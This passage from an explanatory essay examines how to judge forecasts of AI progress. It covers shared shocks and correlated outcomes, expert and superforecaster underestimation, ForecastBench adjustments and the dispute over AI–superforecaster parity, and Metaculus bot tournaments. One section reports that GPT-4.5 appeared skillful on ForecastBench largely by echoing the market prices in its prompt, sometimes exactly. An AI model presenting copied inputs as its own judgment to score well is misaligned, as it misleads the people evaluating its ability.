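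The ρ in the formula is the correlation between scores, which can differ a lot from the correlation between outcomes. The score on one question is p² + (1 − 2p)o, where p is the forecast and o the outcome. A yes raises the score if p is below 50% and lowers it if p is above 50%. A surge of progress that turns many events into yeses therefore worsens a forecaster's scores on the events she thought unlikely and improves them on the ones she thought likely. Jarman and Smith similarly give examples in which correlation in the quantity being forecast is neither necessary nor sufficient for the problem to arise.

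Forecaster A gave five events a 20% chance and five a 70% chance. If every pair of outcomes had a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation of her score would fall from 0.068 to 0.062, because shifts in her scores on the two groups would partly offset each other. If she had given all ten events a 20% chance, the same correlation would raise the standard deviation from 0.076 to 0.127.

The 64 Metaculus questions about AI were probably somewhere in between. In the simplified model used earlier, the community said either 25% or 75% on each question. Suppose it said 25% on 48 of them and 75% on 16, which would fit the low share of yes answers. A correlation of 0.1 between outcomes then makes the 64 questions worth about 26 independent ones, and the standard deviation of the score rises from 0.027 to 0.043. That puts the community's score of 0.207 one standard deviation better than always saying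 50%, instead of 1.6.

This offsetting doesn't help the other check described earlier, which compares the sum of the probabilities with the number of events that happened. A's probabilities add up to 4.5 events. The standard deviation of the count is 1.4 if the outcomes are independent and 2.3 if they have a correlation of 0.2. This check is better at detecting a forecaster who consistently expects too little progress, but a shared shock also distorts it more.

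### A fast world and a slow world

Suppose AI progress over the next two years will be either fast or slow, with equal chance, and nobody can tell which. Each of many events has a 90% chance of happening if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. The honest forecast for each event is therefore 50%.

| Forecast given to every event | Expected score if progress is fast | Expected score if progress is slow | Average |
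|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| 10% | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

Someone who always says 90% scores much worse on average than the honest forecaster, but half the time, when progress is fast, she scores much better. If the events were 64 independent coin flips, she would beat the honest forecaster only about once in a thousand tries. Here any two outcomes have a correlation of 0.64, so 100 questions give about as much information as one and a half independent ones.

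The luck test can also wrongly reject the honest forecaster. She expects 50 events on 100 questions, with a standard deviation of 5 if the outcomes are independent. In the fast world about 90 happen, which is eight standard deviations more than she expected. An analyst who assumed independence would conclude that she had badly underestimated AI progress, although her probabilities were exactly right.

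*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for AI forecasters. A system forecasting American politics in 2025 from the standpoint of 2023 could assume that one candidate wins the presidential election and make all its other forecasts fit. It would fail completely half the time, but it would be much more likely than a calibrated system to come top of a ranking.

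People in tournaments have the same incentive. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, criticized Metaculus tournaments for giving prizes to the top few places, which rewards forecasters for distorting their probabilities. If ten entrants in the two-world example say 50% and two others bet on opposite worlds, one of those two is almost certain to win. Theorists have only recently studied competitions with correlated events. According to Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, in *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*, all earlier work on how to pick a good forecaster while encouraging honest forecasts assumed independent events.

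A question writer can reduce the problem by asking about the shock itself. In the example, one question would ask whether progress will be fast, and the others would ask for the chance of each event if it is and if it isn't. The honest forecaster then says 50% on the first question and 90% or 10% on the others. She scores 0.25 on the first and averages about 0.09 on the rest. With her original 50% forecasts, she scored 0.25 on every question, and about 0.16 of that came from not knowing how fast progress would be.

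### Simulating a shared shock

Anyone who can run the simulation from the luck test can add a shared shock to it. For each simulated period, draw one number S from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, to stand for the pace of AI progress. Then, for each question, draw another number E from the same distribution and compute

Z = √r × S + √(1 − r) × E

The event happens if Z is above a threshold, which is set so that the event has the forecast probability. The threshold is 0.84 for a forecast of 20% and −0.52 for 70%. If fast progress makes a yes less likely, as in a question about whether a record will stand, −S replaces S. The simulation scores the outcomes and repeats thousands of times with a new S each time.

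Each event still happens with the probability the forecaster gave, but the outcomes are now positively correlated. Setting r to 0 makes them independent again. The correlation between outcomes is lower than r, so an outcome correlation of 0.1 requires an r of roughly 0.15 to 0.2.

Choosing r is hard because a set of questions about AI in 2026 contains only one draw of S, so we can't tell from its scores how much S varies. Jarman and Smith can measure dependence by shuffling a long series, because the state of their simulated system changes many times within it. An analyst of AI forecasts can instead run the simulation with several values of r and report the results for each. A verdict of "underestimated progress" is weak if it disappears at an r of 0.2.

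### Todd's review of the forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had slightly overestimated it. He estimates that what the leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

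| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath record at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | about 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
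| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | around 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers), 7% by December 2027 (Todd) | September 2026 |

Todd was more bullish than most people on both benchmarks, but his forecasts were still far too low. His 7% forecast on the mathematical problem has a Brier score of 0.86. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario known for its aggressive pace, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Not every forecast was too slow. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and his median of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

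When Todd published his review in October 2026, only one of the six questions in the table had reached its deadline. Before a deadline, a reviewer can tell that a forecast was too low but not that it was too high. This limitation can't explain why FrontierMath reached 94% against a forecast of 32%, but it does weaken the impression that nearly every error was in the same direction.

Todd's explanation for his early forecasts resembles the two worlds. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether progress would stay on the faster trend or return to the older one. He often forecast something halfway between them, and the faster trend continued.

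Suppose a benchmark would reach 30% on the slow trend and 60% on the fast one, and both were equally likely. A forecast of 45% misses by 15 points either way. A forecaster who puts half her probability on 30% and half on 60% has a CRPS of 7.5 points either way, which is the best anyone could expect. If ten benchmarks all followed the fast trend, ten forecasts of 45% would all be too low for the same reason.

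But Todd attributes only part of this to the trend. He thinks he gave too little weight to further acceleration. He also hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20% when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale. A benchmark that doubles from 2% every six months reaches 32% in two years, while one that gains two points every six months reaches only 10%. The logarithm mistake is an error of method, so it would recur on every benchmark that starts near zero. Todd says he had corrected both this mistake and the halfway forecasts by the end of 2025, and that his forecasts were more accurate after that.

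### The expert panel

Many of Todd's comparisons come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which he joined in August 2025. Murphy and colleagues survey experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

When the Forecasting Research Institute launched the panel, it promised to measure accuracy as the first questions settled at the end of 2025. Its posts on the fourth and eighth rounds of the survey compare only single medians with results and give no score for the whole panel. Those medians were too low. In the fourth round, from November to December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*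 reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

A reader pointed out that this score came from only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a 14% chance on each problem would solve at least five about 5% of the time, and the question counts the best result of any model on any set of problems, so one lucky run can settle it permanently. Todd's figure of 53% would mean solving eight of the 15. The experts' forecasts were probably too low, but by less than "five years of progress in a few weeks" suggests.

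The eighth round gives clearer evidence of an avoidable error. From 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists forecast the longest software task that an AI would, by the end of the year, complete 80% of the time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

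The experts' median implies that the record would double about every seven months, but METR's 50% time horizon had been doubling about every four. At that rate the 80% horizon would reach about 6.4 hours by the end of the year, close to Todd's forecast of 6. By then everybody had seen more than a year of the faster trend, so doubt about whether it would last no longer justified a forecast so far below it. The outcome may never be clear, because METR's plot ended that month. If the question settles on 3.1 hours, the medians will look almost exactly right.

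The panel's groups don't provide independent evidence. In the first three rounds, the Institute made 408 comparisons between kinds of expert and found 32 significant differences, about as many as chance would produce. If computer scientists and economists gave the same forecast and it was too low, that counts as one miss. Superforecasters differed from experts on some questions and usually expected less progress, so fast progress was bound to make them look worse, however good their judgment was.

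### Earlier forecasts

Misses in 2025 and 2026 could all come from one surprise, so forecasts from other years matter more than additional questions from those two. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt published forecasts for four benchmarks, which he had commissioned from professional forecasters. For June 2022 they expected scores of about 13% on MATH, the competition mathematics test, and about 57% on MMLU, the set of exam questions. The actual scores were about 50% and 68%. But the forecasters overestimated progress in the ability of image classifiers to withstand deliberate interference.

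Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts of MATH and MMLU for mid-2023, and later judged that both his and Metaculus's had held up well. Other groups again underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both superforecasters and experts did so in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

### One surprise or a lasting error

If forecasters were calibrated and shocks in separate periods were independent, their medians would be too low in about half of the periods. Suppose forecasters with a lasting bias would be too low in 80% of periods. Medians that are too low in three out of three periods are then about four times as likely with the bias as with calibration, since (0.8/0.5)³ is 4.1. Counting each period once ignores how large the misses were, but it prevents a hundred questions about the same year from counting as a hundred pieces of evidence.

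The three periods are 2021–22, 2022–25 and 2025–26, and they aren't fully separate. The tournament's questions ran until mid-2025, so the reasoning models of late 2024 affected both the second and third periods. If those two periods count as one, the ratio falls to 2.6.

People also choose which forecasts to write about, and large misses are more interesting than good forecasts. The main evidence against a lasting bias is the AI Digest survey, whose median benchmark forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. If that survey counted as a fourth period, in which forecasters didn't underestimate progress, the ratio would fall from 4.1 to 1.6.

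That survey's respondents were unusual, though. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and Epoch AI describes them as probably more bullish about near-term progress than almost anyone else. Two thirds of those on the leaderboard made their forecasts after o3 was announced. Their median benchmark forecasts show that the information available around the start of 2025 was enough to forecast well, so it is harder to blame other groups' lower forecasts on bad luck. Yet even these respondents expected only about half the revenue that the companies reached.

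The evidence therefore favors some real underestimation, especially among superforecasters and academic experts, along with a large shared surprise. The size of the misses supports this more strongly than their direction does. On MATH in 2022, the result was far above the range that Steinhardt's forecasters considered likely. A calibrated forecaster's 90% range should lie entirely below the result only 5% of the time. If biased forecasters' ranges miss this way 30% of the time, one such miss is six times as likely under bias, and misses in two separate periods are 36 times as likely. Medians alone would have to be too low in seven separate periods in a row to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of bias. Surveys that collect ranges can therefore settle whether forecasters are biased years sooner than surveys that collect only medians.

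How people revise their forecasts is another clue. A forecaster who uses her information well can't expect to raise her forecast later, because she would raise it now. A surprise can move everyone's forecast once, but if forecasts keep moving the same way after each round of news, people are reacting too little. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that between two surveys of AI researchers a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the date for full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116. On the expert panel, 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same question about AI's impact by 2040 in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026. Both groups' averages rose, but only 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one point on a ten-point scale, and 11% lowered it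 by that much.

If the recent misses came from one surprise, forecasts made after people had absorbed it should be too high about as often as too low, and 90% ranges should contain the result in about nine out of ten separate periods. If the error is lasting, new forecasts will keep falling short even when forecasters know about the last miss. They should fall short most on benchmarks that start near zero and on revenue that multiplies every year, where the method is at fault, and much less on benchmarks near their ceiling. SWE-bench Verified fits the pattern of a lasting error, since it was the only benchmark in the 2025 survey that forecasters overestimated. One benchmark is very little evidence, but the panel's forecasts for 2027 can test the idea on many more if the scorer waits until the end of that year.

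## Comparing forecasters on the same questions

When a whole panel underestimates AI progress, the outcomes don't show how much of the error anyone could have avoided. Finding out which of two forecasters did better is easier. If both answered the same questions at the same time, the randomness of progress adds the same amount to both expected scores, and subtracting one score from the other cancels that amount.

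### Why the noise cancels

Suppose two forecasters give an event the probabilities a and b, and its chance is q. Their expected scores are (a − q)² + q(1 − q) and (b − q)² + q(1 − q), so

expected difference = (a − q)² − (b − q)²

The noise, q(1 − q), cancels, leaving only the two errors. The analyst doesn't need to know q, because over many questions the difference between the actual scores gets close to the difference between the errors.

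Luck in the outcomes remains. With o for the outcome, the difference between the two squared errors is a² − b² − 2(a − b)o, and its variance is

4(a − b)² q(1 − q)

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov prove this for a forecaster and a market price. The closer the two forecasts are, the less the outcome can change the difference between their Brier scores.

Suppose forecaster C answered the same ten questions as forecaster A, giving 30% to the five events that A put at 20% and 80% to the five that A put at 70%. C's Brier score is 0.205 and A's is 0.225, so C leads by 0.02. If these scores came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.10. Because the questions are the same, the analyst can subtract the squared errors question by question. Every difference is either 0.05 or 0.15 in size, and the standard error of their average is only 0.03.

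C's lead is still too small to rule out luck. If the real chances were 20% and 70%, A's forecasts were perfect and C was lucky. C's error was smaller by exactly 0.02 if the real chances were 40% and 80%, and also if somebody could have known every outcome in advance. We can't tell from the outcomes which of these last two cases is true, but it doesn't matter for this comparison.

### How many questions a comparison takes

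Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 50%. The better forecaster's expected lead is 0.04. The difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.18, more than four times the lead. An analyst wants an 80% chance of detecting the lead, using a two-sided test that finds a difference only 5% of the time when there is none. The number of independent questions she needs is

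(1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / lead² = 7.85 × 0.0336 / 0.0016 ≈ 165

where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. The number rises steeply as the forecasts get closer:

| The other forecaster says | Expected lead of the one who says 70% | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.09 | about 75 |
| 50% | 0.04 | 165 |
| 60% | 0.01 | 660 |
| 65% | 0.0025 | 2,640 |

Metaculus had 64 settled yes/no questions about AI in 2023. Even if the questions had been independent, 64 would not have been quite enough to distinguish a forecaster who correctly said 70% from one who said 40%. Scoring forecasters on the same questions helps most when their forecasts are close. If each question has a 70% chance of resolving yes, distinguishing a forecaster who says 70% from one who says 60% takes about 660 shared questions, or about 3,300 each if they answer separate ones.

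Nechepurenko and Shuvalov made a similar calculation for a forecaster trying to beat a market price. They assume the events have a 50% chance and the forecaster differs from the price by 15 percentage points. Detecting an edge of 0.02 over the market then takes about 350 questions, and detecting an edge of 0.01 takes about 1,400. Their test is one-sided: it checks only whether the forecaster is better than the market. With the stricter test used above, detecting the 0.02 edge would take about 440 questions.

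They also simulated 350 predictions for each of several forecasters. Three forecasters based their predictions on the events' true probabilities rather than the market price, but their scores beat the market's by only 0.003 to 0.005, and none of these differences was statistically significant. By the same formula, confirming a lead of 0.005 would take more than 5,500 questions.

### When forecasters answered different questions

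Forecasters often have no questions in common, especially if they worked in different years. The usual solution is to estimate how hard each question was and adjust the scores. Suppose forecaster D scored 0.20 on one set of questions and forecaster E scored 0.15 on another, and an AI system that answered both sets scored 0.22 on D's and 0.14 on E's. D scored 0.02 better than the system and E scored 0.01 worse, so the best estimate is that D is better than E by 0.03, even though E has the better raw score.

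ForecastBench makes this adjustment on a large scale, because new AI systems keep entering, while the 39 superforecasters answered only one set of questions, in July 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, publishes 500 yes/no questions every two weeks. Half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from data such as share prices and counts of riots. Entrants have to answer at least 95% of the questions, and the organizers enter a forecast of 50% for any they skip.

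Once a market question settles, the organizers measure its difficulty as the squared error of the market's price on the day the forecasts were due. Dataset questions have no price, so the organizers fit a statistical model in which each squared error is the sum of one number for the forecaster and one for the question, and the question's number is its difficulty. This extends the comparison of D and E to every forecaster and question. They then subtract each question's difficulty from the forecaster's squared error and average the results.

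The superforecasters' median forecast beat the market by 0.0173 on the 57 market questions that have settled, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. The organizers add the average difficulty of all market questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026, to get 0.0596, a number that resembles an ordinary Brier score. This converts to 75.6 on the Brier Index. The overall score is the unweighted average of the market and dataset scores, so the superforecasters' 57 market questions count as much as their 521 dataset questions. New systems wait 50 days before they appear on the main leaderboard.

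The adjustment works well in simulations. Dominus reports that the organizers' adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for unadjusted Brier scores. But subtracting a question's difficulty from each forecaster's score is fair only if a hard question adds the same amount to everyone's score. Dominus found that when the market's squared error was 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's was only about 0.067 higher. Forecasters therefore get too much credit on questions that were hard for the market. This hardly affects the superforecasters, whose lead over the market would change from 0.0173 to 0.0179 if they had forecast a typical mix of questions.

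On dataset questions, the adjustment also assumes that the systems linking one period to another forecast as well in the later period as in the earlier one, although their knowledge goes out of date. A year after a model's training data ends, the organizers therefore stop using it to estimate question difficulty. GPT-4.5, the best AI model on the leaderboard in October 2025, shared no questions with the superforecasters, so its comparison with them depended on the models that linked their question sets, and each link adds random error.

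Adding the average difficulty makes a forecaster's Index depend on which questions have settled. The superforecasters' Index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. The questions that settled in between were harder for the market, which raised the average difficulty by 37%. Index values are therefore comparable only if they come from the same day.

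### Peer scores

Metaculus adjusts for difficulty by comparing forecasters with one another. It takes the natural logarithm of the probability each forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster's peer score on a question is her logarithm minus the average of the other forecasters' logarithms, multiplied by 100. If three people give 80%, 60% and 40% to an event that happens, their peer scores are 49.0, 5.9 and −54.9, which add up to zero. A hard question lowers everybody's logarithms, so the subtraction removes much of the effect of difficulty. The rule is still proper, because a forecaster can't influence the forecasts hers is compared with.

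A peer score is fair only if the other forecasters are equally strong on every question. Someone who answers questions that the best forecasters skip will look better than she is, and scores earned against different groups of forecasters aren't comparable. According to Metaculus, the average peer score of its community forecast is 14.8 on the main site. A bot that averages 14.8 against other bots in a tournament is not necessarily as good as the community forecast.

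Peer scores also can't reveal a mistake that everyone makes. If every member of a panel underestimated AI progress by the same amount, their peer scores would all be close to zero, just as they would be if everyone had forecast perfectly.

### The dispute over ForecastBench

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute claimed parity between AI and superforecasters, based mainly on a test of whether each leading AI system was as accurate as the superforecasters' median. The p-value, which is the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two were equally accurate, was 0.41 for the AI system Cassi and 0.14 to 0.16 for systems from Google DeepMind and xAI. Cassi was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

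These p-values are too high to show a difference, but they don't prove the forecasters are equal. On market questions, Dominus gives Cassi a lead over the market of 0.0220 (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403) and the superforecasters a lead of 0.0173 (0.0016 to 0.0354). Cassi and the superforecasters answered different questions, so the uncertainties in the two leads combine. Cassi's advantage over the superforecasters is 0.005, give or take about 0.024. The superforecasters could still be better by almost 0.02, the size of their overall lead over the best AI model in October 2025. The Institute acknowledged that the intervals overlapped substantially and that the results fitted parity better than an AI lead.

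Good Judgment objected eight days later in *Not So Fast*. The company sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. It argued that the Institute was comparing constantly improving AI systems with forecasts that people had made largely alone in July 2024, with little chance to update them. Good Judgment's own forecasters discuss questions in teams and revise their answers, and the company cites experiments in which teams beat individuals. According to its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, about eight superforecasters answered each question, while even the company's basic projects use at least 16.

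The age of the human forecasts is less of a problem than it sounds, because the superforecasters were compared with the 2024 market and the AI systems are compared with today's. The comparison holds if the market forecasts as well now as it did then, but nobody has shown this. The objection about teams is stronger, because the parity result applies to the median of people who forecast once. It doesn't show that an AI would match a team of superforecasters who kept updating their forecasts.

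Good Judgment also pointed to a Financial Times test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system only matched the market, and its explanations mentioned relying on market prices. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, citing September 2025, when they put the chance of a rate cut at 100% and the market was in the low 90s. But that gave them a Brier score lead of less than 0.01 on one question, and the Fed decides on rates only eight times a year.

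Dominus instead compared the entrants with the market price. He found that none reliably beat it, but this finding depends on the correction for testing 527 entrants. Without the correction, the p-value was 0.004 for Cassi's lead and 0.017 for the superforecasters'. Dominus argues that these two need no correction, because other people had singled them out before he ran his tests.

That defense works better for the superforecasters than for Cassi. The organizers chose the superforecasters as the human benchmark in 2024, before any outcomes were known. The Institute named Cassi in July 2026 because it was at the top of the leaderboard, and Dominus's August analysis presumably included most of the outcomes that put it there. Cassi's lead is therefore partly a result of selection, and its p-value overstates the evidence. The evidence that the superforecasters beat the market is cleaner, but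 it comes from only 57 questions.

The Institute promised a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026 to replace the old benchmark. Good Judgment expects the new round to have the same faults unless the superforecasters can work in teams and update their forecasts.

### Professionals against bots

Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and a team of ten bots answer the same questions. It picks the bot team by its results on separate questions, so that luck in the selection doesn't also raise the team's score. On yes/no questions, it takes the median of each team's forecasts. The professionals can talk to one another, which answers one of Good Judgment's objections, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts.

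The head-to-head score on a question is 100 × ln(bot team's probability for what happened / professionals' probability), so a negative average means the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores for every season:

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
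| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The last interval is an estimate from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports. A score of −20 means that where the professionals gave 70% to what happened, the bots typically gave about 57%. By summer 2026 the bots' figure was 69.8%, but the interval ranges from about 65% to 74%. The average gap has almost vanished, but it is not yet clear which team is better. Metaculus similarly warned that the spring result should not be confused with a tie.

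The individual rankings are less even, with professionals taking the top four places and six of the top ten in summer 2026, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. The choice of bots also matters, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. In July Good Judgment cited the professionals' large lead as evidence for human forecasters, but the spring and summer results have since removed most of that support.

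### The best of hundreds

Someone will finish first in a ranking even if all the entrants are equally good. In the spring 2026 bot tournament, the top ten bots had average scores between 13.2 and 18.9, and the typical 95% interval was about 8.5 points wide. If all 173 bots had been equally good, with independent luck of that size, the luckiest would have finished almost six points above the average. The top ten were much further above the average than that, so they were clearly better than most bots. But luck could easily explain the order among the ten.

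Short records make this worse. One bot answered only 51 of the 297 questions, and its average would have put it in the top five. Metaculus ranks bots by total points instead, so it placed 41st.

Early leads can also disappear. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. By mid-April, as more questions settled, three of the four had dropped below them. Such leads may not always be luck, though, since 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on the same leaderboard in July.

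The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines, has the same weakness. AI systems finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. No AI had won before. But each Cup has only about fifty questions, and every such contest involves "a heavy dose of luck", according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, even a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies compares these wins to exhibition results. The Cup is good evidence that AI systems now compete with the best people, but one season can't show which is better.

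### Later forecasts and copied ones

A forecaster who answers later has more information, so the noise doesn't fully cancel. Her expected lead includes the average squared change in the best available forecast between the two dates. If the news typically moves that forecast by ten percentage points, she gains 0.01 without having more skill. That is as large as the expected lead of someone who correctly says 70% over someone who says 60%. In the Metaculus comparison, the professionals had three days for each question and the bots answered in the last hour and a half, so any advantage from late news went to the bots.

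A forecaster can also look skillful by copying a good forecast. GPT-4.5 led ForecastBench's AI models on market questions in October 2025, although newer models had entered. Its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price. In August 2026, an entrant that only repeated the price it was shown would have matched or beaten 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard. It would have ranked the same as an entrant that reached the same numbers independently.

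Two good forecasters should often agree, so close agreement with the market doesn't prove copying. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right. The variance formula can help check for copying, because luck has almost no effect on the score gap between the market and an entrant who stays very close to the price. That entrant's lead or deficit will be tiny and precisely measured. A forecaster who adds information has to differ from the price, and risks a worse score by doing so.

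### A lead that comes from one shock

Shared shocks, such as a surge in AI progress, distort comparisons between forecasters more than they distort single scores. The effects of a surge partly cancel within one forecaster's score, but not in a comparison between an optimist and a pessimist about the pace of AI. If the optimist gives a higher probability than the pessimist to every event that fast progress makes more likely, each such event that happens improves her score relative to the pessimist's.

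The score differences are then as correlated as the outcomes. If 165 independent questions would be enough to distinguish a correct 70% forecast from a 50% forecast, the same number of questions with a correlation of 0.1 provides only as much information as about nine independent ones. Superforecasters usually expect slower AI progress than experts do, so an analyst needs results from periods with different rates of progress to tell whether experts forecast better. Questions on which superforecasters expect faster progress than experts would also help. For the bot tournament, Metaculus gives less weight to questions whose outcomes are likely to be correlated.

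### Whether the better forecaster is good enough

A relative score shows which forecaster is more accurate, but not whether either is accurate enough for a particular decision. Suppose a company can spend $1 million on a precaution that would prevent a $10 million loss if an AI system gained a dangerous ability. The precaution is worth buying if the chance of that is above 10%. One forecaster says 6%, another says 2%, and the real chance is 20%. The first forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.013 lower (better), and about 50 independent questions of this kind would be enough to detect the difference. But both forecasts are below 10%, so the company would wrongly skip the precaution whichever one it used.

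The analyst could also have found the problem with those 50 questions. The better forecaster's probabilities add up to three, but about ten of the events would happen. To see this, the analyst has to compare the forecasts with the outcomes as well as with each other.

The questions may also differ from the ones the decision depends on. Good Judgment complains that ForecastBench's market questions include whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, and says its own clients ask about new situations with little data. People making decisions often want to know what will happen if they act. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. In November 2026, the Institute's staff thought AI was still behind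 the best superforecasters on these questions, and were preparing a new test.
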